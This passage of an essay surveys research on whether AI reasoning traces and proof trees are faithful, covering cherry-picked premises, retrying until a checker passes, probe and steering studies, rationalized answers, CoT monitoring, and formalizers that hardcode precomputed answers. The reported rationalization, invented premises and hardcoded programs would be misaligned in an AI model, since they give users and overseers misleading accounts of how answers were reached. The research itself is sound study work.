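Fortnow comes close to stating this view in *Why read proofs anymore?*, a dialogue loosely based on a conversation with his co-blogger Bill Gasarch. He says he can't get excited about reading the new AI proofs. When Gasarch asks whether he wants to know if the theorems are correct, Fortnow answers that they are "mostly Lean-verified". He thinks people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving other theorems. But the dialogue is only about theorems, and he doesn't extend the point to a medical diagnosis or a recommendation about runways.

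Even in mathematics, readers should take some care with a proof that passes a formal check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 papers that OpenAI had released the month before. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, the sort of mistake Lean catches. The post treats Lean code as an important signal, but advises readers to run some tests on AI-written code before relying on it.

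### What strict deduction allows a reader to ignore

Mathematical proofs start from axioms and earlier theorems that other mathematicians already accept, and their steps are strictly deductive. Strict deduction has a property that logicians call monotonicity:

`if P entails C, then P and Q together entail C`

If a conclusion follows from a set of premises, it still follows when any further information is added. A reader who can confirm the premises can therefore ignore everything the proof left out, including why the system picked those premises.

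Often, though, the reader can't confirm the premises. The densities in Lyu and colleagues' pear example are easy to look up, but most users of a system that answers questions about rare diseases can't check its premises and have to rely on its judgment. It then matters a great deal whether the system wrote a premise because it had good evidence or because it needed one to complete the proof.

Translation raises a similar difficulty. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* that a valid formal proof may rest on an unfaithful formalization.

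Most proof trees in this field aren't strict. As with the runway proofs, further facts can overturn their conclusions. Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough, and most patients with those symptoms this month have had the flu. It is reasonable to conclude that the patient probably has the flu. Then a reliable flu test comes back negative. Both premises are still true, but the conclusion is no longer reasonable. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible, or revisable. The monotonicity rule doesn't apply to it, so a reader of a revisable proof does need to know what the proof left out.

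### Ten findings, three of them on display

A small calculation shows how much an omission can matter. Suppose a new drug is equally likely to be better or worse than an old one, so the odds that it is better are 1 to 1. Of ten findings, five each double the odds and five each halve them. The findings are independent in the sense that, once we know whether the drug is better, one finding carries no information about the others, so we can multiply their effects.

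| Findings the reader receives | Odds that the drug is better | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three favorable ones | 2³ = 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Three unfavorable ones | (1/2)³ = 1 to 8 | 11% |

A proof from the three favorable findings can be flawless. Its premises are true, and 89% is the correct result for someone who has only those findings and no reason to think that anyone chose them for being favorable. The proof from the three unfavorable findings is just as good. As in the runway example, each proof uses only the findings that support one side.

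The calculation also shows the effect of not knowing how the system chose its premises. Suppose that each finding has a 2/3 chance of being favorable if the drug is better and a 1/3 chance if it is worse, so that a favorable finding doubles the odds that the drug is better. If someone draws three of the ten findings at random and all three are favorable, a reader should still raise the probability that the drug is better to 89%.

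Now suppose the reader knows that the system looks for favorable findings and will display three whenever it can find three among the ten. If the drug is better, there are at least three in 99.7% of cases. But if the drug is worse, there are still at least three in 70% of cases, so the display is weak evidence:

`odds = 0.997 / 0.701 = 1.42 to 1, or a probability of 59%`

The reader has the same three true findings in both cases. The difference between 89% and 59% comes entirely from how the system found its premises. For revisable reasoning, how a proof was found can therefore affect how strongly it supports its conclusion, which is a serious problem for the view that only the displayed reasons count.

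A defender can reply that the reader needs the other seven findings, not an account of how the system works. I find no fault in that reply as far as it goes, because a reader who saw all ten findings would get 50% without knowing anything about the selector.

But then someone has to confirm that there are only ten. A system could add the premise "these are all the relevant findings", and a reader could not check that premise from the tree. The reply works best when someone other than the system compiles the evidence, as in a complete set of trial results. Otherwise the reader needs to know something about how the system chose the evidence.

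### Trying until a proof passes

The history of a proof also matters when the check is fallible. Suppose that a checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad proofs, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. If a system writes one bad proof of a false claim, the checker will probably catch it. If the system is committed to the claim and writes 20 bad proofs, the chance that at least one passes is

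`1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64`

The user receives the proof that passed and never learns about the other 19. A valid proof would be enough here too, but the user knows only that this one passed a check, and how strongly that suggests the proof is valid depends on the number of attempts.

Lean almost never accepts a bad step, but a model checking a proof in ordinary English might, and the belief bias that Clark and colleagues found in GPT-4 makes this a real worry. Current models are surely better than GPT-4 at spotting bad steps, but they are also better at writing bad steps that look right.

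### Checking an answer and predicting a system

People use proof trees to check whether a particular answer is right, and also to learn what determines the system's answers, so that they can predict how it will answer other questions. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these two purposes.

A valid proof from confirmed premises is enough to check an answer if the steps are strict. If the steps are revisable, the reader also needs the rest of the evidence or some knowledge of how the system selected the evidence in the proof. Faithfulness may help provide this information, but the reader can also get it in other ways.

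A valid tree can, however, mislead someone who uses it to predict a program's answers. The crude program answers the airport question by matching words, then attaches a valid tree that gives good grounds for building more runways. If that option were reworded as "Giving planes more places to take off and land", the premises would support it equally well, so anyone who took the tree for the program's reasoning would expect the same choice. But the program chose the original option largely because of the word "runways", so it may well choose something else after the rewording.

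No one could have predicted this from the tree's validity. Validity is a relation between the premises and one conclusion, and it doesn't limit what the system does with the next question. To predict that, a reader needs causal information about which changes to the question would change the answer. Barez and colleagues make the connection to prediction when they say that people can rely on complete reasoning to predict a model's behavior.

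They also describe a real case, from research by Jack Lindsey and others on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the model's computation worked like a lookup table, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60". But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method proves that the sum is 95, but it is a poor guide to which sums the model will get wrong. Someone who carries digits correctly should add long numbers about as reliably as short ones, and nothing suggests that this is true of the model's actual method.

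The same distinction applies to Barez and colleagues' medical example. A doctor who can verify a diagnosis may not need to know that the model copied it from similar cases, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model for future patients does, because copying will fail on patients who resemble the old cases only superficially.

Mathematicians rarely face this second problem. A researcher who studies the proof of VP ≠ VNP for its techniques is learning about mathematics, and those techniques work regardless of how Claude found them. If Claude proposes another theorem, Lean can check the new proof separately. Users depend more on being able to predict a system as it gives more answers that nobody will check individually.

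### How much faithfulness prediction needs

We don't usually demand that people's stated reasons match what went on in their heads, so it may seem unfair to demand it of machines. Barez and colleagues give three reasons to treat machines differently. In critical fields, we can check people's reasoning against other evidence, such as official documents and licenses. Training can teach a model to hide an objective, while people don't normally learn to separate their stated reasons from their real thoughts. And we are allowed to inspect a model's internal computations, while law and morality forbid us from freely doing the same to people.

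The first reply partly supports the other side, since a checked proof is also a test against outside evidence. The example of a doctor's license is stronger, because a license is evidence about how the doctor will treat future patients, and a valid proof doesn't provide that kind of evidence. A license doesn't, however, establish that the doctor's diagnosis of one patient is right.

Prediction may still not require full faithfulness. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asks whether reasoning text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, not whether it contains everything. METR treats the text more as a scratchpad that a model uses for hard tasks than as a story about its thinking.

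In the experiment, three models received math problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer, so a right answer meant that the model had used the clue. METR distinguishes strict faithfulness, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, from relaxed faithfulness, which is also satisfied if the text contains every major step of working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The model made up the dream, so the text isn't strictly faithful, but it meets the relaxed standard because it includes every step from the clue to 23.

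Some clues were too complicated for the models to use without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly failed even the relaxed standard. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then judged from the problem, the reasoning and the answer whether the first model had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of these cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. It detected about 99% even when the clue was so simple that the models often didn't mention it.

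METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and it acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often. It also warns against taking reasoning text at face value.

METR's detector used the text as evidence of what had caused the answer, so these results don't test the view that a reasonable explanation is valuable even if the model reached its answer another way, though they are sometimes grouped with it. The detector needed the text to contain some trace of the cause, and a valid proof need not contain any. A finished proof tree would probably give such a detector less evidence than free-form text does, because it leaves out the false starts and asides in which a borrowed answer is likely to show.

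## Evidence: is the answer fixed before the reasoning is written?

The model that wrote a proof may contain evidence of what caused the answer, even if the proof itself doesn't. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers. If a probe can predict the model's answer before the model has written any reasoning, that answer may already be fixed, or what researchers call pre-committed.

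### Predicting the answer from activations

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small Google and Alibaba models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to decide whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as a man speaking into his iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether an action was socially appropriate, whether a sentence about sports was plausible, and whether a statement fitted clues about the order of three objects. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe used the activations at the final colon.

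To build the probe, they took 500 questions of each kind, averaged the activations for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

`w = average before "yes" − average before "no"`

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. A new question scores high if its activations point in nearly the same direction. Cox and colleagues randomly assigned the options to A and B, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

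They measured success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the probability that the probe gave a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model later answered "yes" than to a randomly chosen one that it later answered "no", so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | AUC, range over five models | Average accuracy without reasoning | Average gain from reasoning |
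|---|---|---|---|
| Social appropriateness | 0.99–1.00 | 85.8% | −0.2 points |
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78.4% | +1.2 points |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 72.2% | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 68.6% | +9.7 points |

On three tasks, the probe could usually predict a model's answer before the model had written anything. It was less accurate on logical deduction. Reasoning helped most on that task, so Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out those answers as they write.

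That explanation is plausible, but the results fit it only loosely. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the probe did much better. The 9-billion-parameter model gained 24 points from reasoning on logical deduction, far more than any other model, yet its AUC of 0.88 was the highest of the five on that task. Across the four tasks, accuracy without reasoning seems to predict the AUC slightly better than the gain from reasoning does, though four tasks is a small sample.

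A high AUC also doesn't prove that the model has already fixed its answer. The probe may detect that a sentence puts an iPhone in the Second World War, which is enough to predict the answer whether or not the model has reached it. Cox and colleagues similarly think their probes found general concepts such as "implausible" rather than a stored answer such as "A".

A low AUC also doesn't prove that the model needs its reasoning. In another test, the researchers took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with three dots. On logical deduction, no model changed more than 20% of its answers, and two of the five changed none. Those models could apparently reach the same answers without the text, perhaps during the final processing after the dots, which the probe didn't measure.

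### Pushing the model toward the other answer

To find out whether the direction w influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing:

`new activations = old activations + α × w`

This intervention, called steering, pushes the model toward "yes" when α is positive and toward "no" when α is negative. The control used random vectors of the same length at right angles to w.

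Steering along w changed more answers than random control pushes did in every combination of model and task. The strongest random pushes still generally changed about half of the answers, as we would expect from a model so disrupted that it guesses. The contrast was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

The steering continued through the final answer, so it may have made the word "yes" more likely at the last moment without changing any earlier commitment. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and don't claim to know which happened. Their result shows that a direction present before the reasoning can affect the answer, but not that it normally does.

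Some of the steered models invented a premise to fit the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another was given a puzzle where Mel finished above Ada, wrote that Ada had therefore finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada came first. Other models stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. One wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

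GPT-5-mini sorted these cases by whether they contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200, 47 had only a false premise, 40 had only an unsupported conclusion, and 108 had both faults. Cases with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger. Some cases were therefore tidy rationalizations, but over half were just bad reasoning, as one might expect from a model with altered activations.

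### Models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The AUC stayed above 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower on the other tasks, and steering along w worked no better than the control. They suspect that such models do more of their reasoning in the text.

Other results on reasoning models are mixed. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether reasoning models would call an outside tool, in some cases before the first word of reasoning. Steering changed between 7% and 79% of these decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. Steering may have worked here because deciding whether to use a tool could be more of a snap judgment than solving a puzzle is.

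*Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, describes a clear case in which the answer was not fixed before the reasoning. Its model decides whether to intervene or hold back. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 from the prompt text alone. This comparison helps separate what the model has worked out from what could be guessed from the wording. With reasoning switched off, the AUC at the same place in the prompt was 0.997, so whether the model had already committed to a decision at that point depended on whether it was about to reason.

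How early the answer is fixed depends a lot on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in the reasoning, it compared a probe's prediction of the answer, the answer the model gave when forced to stop there, and another model's prediction from the text so far. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the text didn't reveal the answer until later. On graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually.

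They measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the outside reader improved as the text went on, with 0 meaning they improved together. DeepSeek-R1 had a mismatch of 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS had 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text lagged behind what the probe could detect. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on recall questions and 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy.

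Much the same seems to happen when a model decides whether to refuse a harmful request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) covers four reasoning models, and in all of them the reasoning mostly completed a decision that was evident early on. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would rationalize an answer hinted at in the prompt.

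### Asking the question backwards

Researchers can also detect rationalization without looking inside a model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Answering "no" to both is a contradiction if the two sizes differ.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. The same fact should have led it to answer "yes" when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, but it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those, it argued that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful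 sense. Either argument might be plausible on its own, but it is hard to accept both, because the first depends on comparing places on different continents.

Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 such pairs and asked each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met two conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, and the correct answer to the version it did worse on had to go against its general lean toward "yes" or "no" on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance had 0.04%, or two pairs. An earlier version of the paper gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed more ambiguous questions.

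Rewording a question might also make a model recall different facts, so some unfaithful pairs could come from faulty recall instead of a preset answer. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, only the facts changed, for example when a model gave two release dates for the same film. In a median of 18%, the facts stayed the same but the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the lean toward "yes" or "no" was partly present in the activations before the reasoning began.

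These rates are low, but they don't measure how often models choose an answer before writing the reasoning. A model that first chooses the right answer to both questions and then makes up reasons still passes this test.

The same researchers found gaps in the reasoning behind correct answers to competition mathematics problems. One problem asked for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for n = 1, tried a single example for n = 2, and claimed after a "careful examination" that no larger n works. The answer is right, but one failed example does not prove it. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that step obviously invalid.

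### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Before probes became common in this work, researchers mostly edited the reasoning text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. If that answer matched the one given after the full reasoning, the remaining sentences probably hadn't affected it. The score in the table is roughly the share of answers that differed from the final one, averaged over the cuts.

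| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Gain from reasoning | Truncation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | +15 points | 0.44 |
| Civil service logic questions | 42% | +1 | 0.26 |
| Common misconceptions | 59% | +4 | 0.11 |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 68% | +4 | 0.12 |
| Completing a text | 71% | −5 | 0.12 |
| Elementary science | 82% | +3 | 0.07 |
| Grade-school science, hard | 88% | +2 | 0.05 |
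| Grade-school science, easy | 96% | +1 | 0.02 |

The accuracy gained from reasoning is again a poor predictor of how much the model's answers depend on the text it writes. Reasoning raised accuracy on the logic questions by only one point, yet only the algebra answers depended more on the text. Accuracy without reasoning is a much better predictor: the higher it was, the less the answers depended on the text. Lanham and colleagues suggest this explanation for algebra and logic. They also found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks.

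Whether an answer depends on the reasoning is a slightly different question from whether the reasoning is faithful. Wan and colleagues found that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model strongly favored one option beforehand, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when its preference was weak.

Lanham and colleagues' other main test was to insert a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. The results were similar, with the most changed answers on algebra and the fewest on easy science. But newer models make this test harder to interpret. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata inserted false facts, wrong steps and random characters into the reasoning of nine models. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, often by writing something like "wait" or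 "let me check" and then correcting the error. A model that notices and corrects a mistake is using its reasoning, but under the older test, its unchanged answer would count as a sign that it wasn't.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied the deletion test to 16 newer models. They removed one sentence at a time and counted how often the answer changed. On grade-school math, the answer changed 9% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 88% for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 90% for two versions of DeepSeek-R1.

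They conclude that most models' reasoning is decorative unless the developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. I would treat this conclusion with caution, because removing one sentence from a repetitive argument may change nothing even if the model relies on the argument as a whole. Grok-4's developer also hadn't disclosed how the model was trained, so they used its behavior to class Grok-4 among the models without such training. The comparison is therefore partly circular.

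Some of the accuracy figures also look wrong. Kimi-K2.5 supposedly judged only 3% of reviews correctly as positive or negative when it answered without reasoning. Guessing would get about half right, so the model must have failed to give usable answers, despite the researchers' attempts to rule this out.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, replace the yes-or-no question of whether the answer changed with a score. If p is the probability that the model gives its answer after reasoning, and q is the probability that it gives the same answer when told not to reason, then

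`necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)`

The score is 0.91 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and 0 when p and q are equal. To check the measure, they trained a model to write out reasoning for problems whose answers were in the prompt, and the measure identified it. This is a fairly easy case because the model only had to copy the answer.

A toy setting makes it clearer why a model would learn to ignore its own steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models on arithmetic that wraps around at 97, so that −1 counts as 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, the model writes the step 18 − 19 and then the answer, 96. If the 18 is then changed to 40, a model that uses its written step will answer 21, while one that skips it will still answer 96.

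Models trained on clean examples used the written step to reach the answer. When enough of the training examples contained wrong steps, the models learned to ignore the step and work out the answer from the original problem. Both kinds of model can write the same correct text, so telling them apart requires an intervention, such as changing the step.

### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

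Nearly all of these experiments concern free-form text. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) directly compares free-form reasoning with question decomposition, which is closer to a proof tree. For example, to determine whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, a model generates and answers a subquestion about when each band formed, then compares the dates.

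They tried this in two ways. In one, the model wrote all the sub-questions and answers in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, the model answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question. It was then given the original question with the sub-questions and their answers, and gave a final answer. This separation resembles the one in selection-inference. They tested one Anthropic model on 1,200 questions from four datasets.

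| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score, out of 100 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

In the middle column, splitting the reasoning into sub-questions made the answer much more sensitive to mistakes in the reasoning, but it also made the model more likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. Only the separate contexts reduced that effect. So a more structured format makes the answer depend more on the written reasoning, but keeping irrelevant influences out of that reasoning requires hiding them from the model that writes it.

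Even with the separate contexts, the loss was 9.2 points. The model still received the user's suggestion when it chose the sub-questions and when it combined the answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that at the last stage it can ignore sub-answers that don't fit its bias. Sometimes the sub-answers supported several options, and the model picked one without explaining why. A second bias test, in which the right option in every worked example was A, showed no clear difference between the methods.

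The separation lowered accuracy by about four points, though it still beat answering directly after worked examples, at 79.7%. In a summary of the work, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the researchers wrote that they had very low confidence that this drop would generalize, and that they expected training to do better than prompting.

Much of the later work has been on training, mostly with free-form text. Arcuschin and colleagues list several examples, including one in which training models to mention what had influenced them reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. Prompting alone seems to do little. When Basu and Chakraborty told one model to explain why each of its steps was necessary, it wrote more about their importance, but the share of steps that mattered was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% under the ordinary prompt.

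### From free-form text to proof trees

Cutting or corrupting the written reasoning can't show when a system that is faithful by construction reached its answer, and neither can the random-context test of selection-inference. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning may still affect such systems.

A more informative experiment would probe the selector for an answer just before it picks its first premises, then steer it toward the other answer while leaving the inference model unchanged. The result would be easier to interpret than that of Cox and colleagues' experiment, because the steering couldn't directly affect the final words. If the selector then picked premises that supported the other answer, its early leaning would be a cause of the proof.

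Proof trees block some of the failures that steering produced. The selector in selection-inference couldn't have written that Ada finished above Mel, and a decent check of each step would reject the conclusion about limes. Neither protection helps if the model picks true premises that favor one side, as in the runway example. Cox and colleagues' questions had definite right answers, so the models had little opportunity to do this.

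The risk that the answer is fixed before the reasoning is written is probably greatest when a model can answer without reasoning. Among proof-tree tests, that risk is highest for EntailmentBank, whose grade-school science questions resemble the ones at the bottom of Lanham and colleagues' table. ProofWriter's puzzles use made-up facts, so a model can't recall the answers, though a strong model may solve short puzzles without writing out the steps. Faithful reasoning on ProofWriter is therefore weak evidence of faithful reasoning on science questions.

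Often this does little harm, because a model's quick answer to an easy question is usually right. It does more harm when a question only looks easy. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-8B, that the car wash was 100 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts, and letting it reason first barely helped. Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read the first model's activations just before its answer appeared. The reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 cases, including five of the six in which the first model went on to answer "drive". These readings are only suggestive, because the sample is tiny and they depended heavily on how Jo worded the question.

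A proof tree could easily support the same bad advice. Its premises might be that 100 meters is a short distance and that short trips are usually better on foot. Both are true, and the conclusion follows by the field's informal standard, but the tree would leave out that the car has to be there.

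## Evidence: do translators solve the problem before the solver does?

A formalizer is supposed to leave the solving to a solver. But many current formalizers are reasoning models, which write at length in free-form text before writing the program, and they can solve the problem in that text. The program may then recompute the answer or only print it.

In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) asked models to combine 1, 4, 6 and 12 into an expression equal to 24. GPT-3.5 wrote a program that tried different combinations. The newer GPT-4o-mini guessed an expression in text and used code only to check it. One of its guesses was (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which equals 25, not 24.

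In *CoRT*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use code for mathematics and found a similar pattern. Most of the model's code checked results that it had already worked out in prose (68% in one passage of the paper, 82% in another). Amonkar and colleagues labeled 160 samples of reasoning for their "reality check" on formalizers, and fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's samples were mainly about writing code. In some of the others, the model solved the problem and copied its solution into a program with no constraints.

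### Sorting programs by what they take from the reasoning

In their follow-up study of solver-like behavior, Amonkar and colleagues examined 2,000 pairs, each made up of reasoning and a program. They gave three reasoning models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3.8-27B) 100 problems of each of four kinds: finding a meeting time for several people, planning a day of meetings around a city, solving logic grid puzzles, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

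GPT-OSS and Qwen translated every problem twice, once into a declarative language (Z3 or PDDL) and once into plain Python, an imperative language. In a declarative language, the program defines what counts as a solution and a solver finds one, while in Python the model has to write the search itself. DeepSeek used only one language for each kind of problem because the model behind its online service changed during the study. The Python and Z3 prompts included an instruction to write a program that solves the problem "rather than solving it yourself in prose".

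Solver-like behavior is reasoning text that assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns. Amonkar and colleagues illustrate it with a small puzzle in which Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. "Give each person a number from 1 to 3" is ordinary translation, while "Neither Cy nor Bob can have chair 1, so it must be Ann's" is solver-like.

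Two arrangements satisfy the rules, Ann–Bob–Cy and Ann–Cy–Bob. Suppose the model settles on Ann–Cy–Bob while reasoning. The study sorts programs into four categories by how much of such an answer they copy. The invented programs below show how the categories differ.

| Category | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Prints "Ann 1, Cy 2, Bob 3" without computing anything |
| Partly fixed | Puts Ann in chair 1 from the start and searches only for the other two chairs |
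| Steered | Searches all six arrangements under both rules, but with a preference for Bob on the far right, added so that the search returns Ann–Cy–Bob |
| Independent | Searches all six arrangements under both rules and returns the first one that fits |

The independent program might well print Ann–Bob–Cy, which is also right.

One of the real hardcoded programs only prints a list of four sentences. They repeat the schedule that GPT-OSS had already worked out in its reasoning, in which the user waits until 10:58, travels for 17 minutes and meets Robert from 11:15 to 1:15. In a steered program, Qwen wrote down the itinerary it thought was "likely expected" and then gave its search a tie-break that would return that itinerary.

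Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, did most of the labeling. One of the researchers wrote all the human labels, and Gemma agreed with them on 103 of 110 paragraphs when deciding whether each was solver-like. The evidence that the program labels are accurate is weaker. The researcher agreed with 38 of 40 but had seen Gemma's reasons for them, and the only blind check, on 20 programs, used labels from a second model.

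### Most programs recompute an answer the model already had

Solver-like text appeared in 85% of the reasoning samples and made up 24% of all the reasoning. In 77% of samples, the solver-like text included a complete answer before the model wrote the program.

Yet only 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran used any of that answer. Of these, 88 were partly fixed, 47 were hardcoded and 28 were steered. GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 hardcoded programs, all in Python for the meeting-planning task. The count excludes programs that failed, including most of Qwen's Z3 programs for the same task.

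Translation adds no guarantee when the program only prints an answer, but such programs were rare. About nine in ten working programs did their own search.

Critics can point out that the translator's reasoning usually contained the answer before the solver produced one. When the reasoning contained a complete answer and an independent program also printed one, the two matched in 88% of 1,174 cases. This is weak evidence of copying, because the answers in the reasoning were mostly right (DeepSeek's were wrong 2% of the time, Qwen's 11% and GPT-OSS's 13%), and correct answers to a puzzle with only one solution must match.

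The extra work didn't seem to help either. Among attempts at the same problem, when the share of solver-like text was ten percentage points higher, the chance that the program was right differed by less than one point.

### When the earlier answer is wrong

Cases where the model had already reached a wrong answer are more informative, because a program that recomputes the answer could correct it.

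| Program | Cases with a wrong earlier answer | Programs that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 19 | 0 |
| Partly fixed | 13 | 1 |
| Steered | 2 | 2 |
| Independent | 84 | 32% |

The zero for hardcoded programs is true almost by definition, since a program hardcoded to print a wrong answer can't print a right one. Of the 84 independent programs, about 27 printed a right answer despite the mistake in the reasoning, but 37 printed exactly the same wrong answer.

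A shared misreading could explain many of those 37. If a model mistakes the time a friend arrives for the time the friend leaves, its own solution and its program will be wrong in the same way, even if the program takes nothing from the solution. This is plausible because wrongly stated constraints were the most common fault in the group's earlier paper. But Amonkar and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma may also have missed subtler ways the earlier answer got into the program.

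One program that Gemma labeled independent shows that this label can be hard to assign. Emily, Melissa and Frank need a half-hour meeting on Monday, and Frank doesn't want to meet after 9:30. GPT-OSS considered whether this meant that the meeting had to start or end by 9:30. It then found that 9:00 to 9:30 was the only free slot. While planning the code, it referred back to this solution and decided to require an end by 9:30 "to be safe".

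The program searched every possible start time, and the choice between the two readings of the constraint made no difference because Melissa was busy from 9:30 anyway. Still, the model decided what the constraint meant after it had found the answer. The study counts this as interpretation, which is reasonable in this case. But on a problem where the two readings gave different answers, a real search could return an answer that the model had chosen in advance.

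The 32% may also be too high. Gemma had to extract the earlier answers to meeting-planning problems from long reasoning, and it sometimes combined two tentative itineraries into one that didn't work. The model's actual answer may have been right in those cases, so a program that also got it right would not have corrected an error.

### Why checking the output can't tell

The usual way to evaluate a formalizer is to run its program and check the answer. All 26 hardcoded programs for which the earlier answer was right passed this check. In every category, programs gave the right answer at least 93% of the time when the earlier answer was right.

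A stricter answer checker couldn't fix this fault, because a program that only prints "Ann 1, Cy 2, Bob 3" produces the same output as one that finds this arrangement by searching.

Changing the problem does distinguish these programs. Suppose the rule now bars Cy from chair 2 instead of chair 1. The independent program returns a new arrangement that fits, while the hardcoded one still prints the old arrangement, which is now wrong. The partly fixed program still finds a valid arrangement because Ann can still have chair 1. If the new rule instead puts Cy in chair 1, the partly fixed program fails to find a solution.

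Running this test on a large scale requires programs that accept new data. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) had models write programs that receive their data only when they run. It tested them on 100 kinds of problem with 4,577 sets of data, typically about 60 for each kind. A program that repeated one stored answer would fail on nearly all of those sets.

Their results also show that an answer a program finds independently can still be wrong. When three models wrote their own search in Python, 61% to 86% of the solutions the programs returned were correct. When the models only stated the constraints through a Python interface to a solver, 84% to 89% were correct. The self-written programs sometimes replaced a complete search with a quick approximation, especially when the prompt asked for speed.

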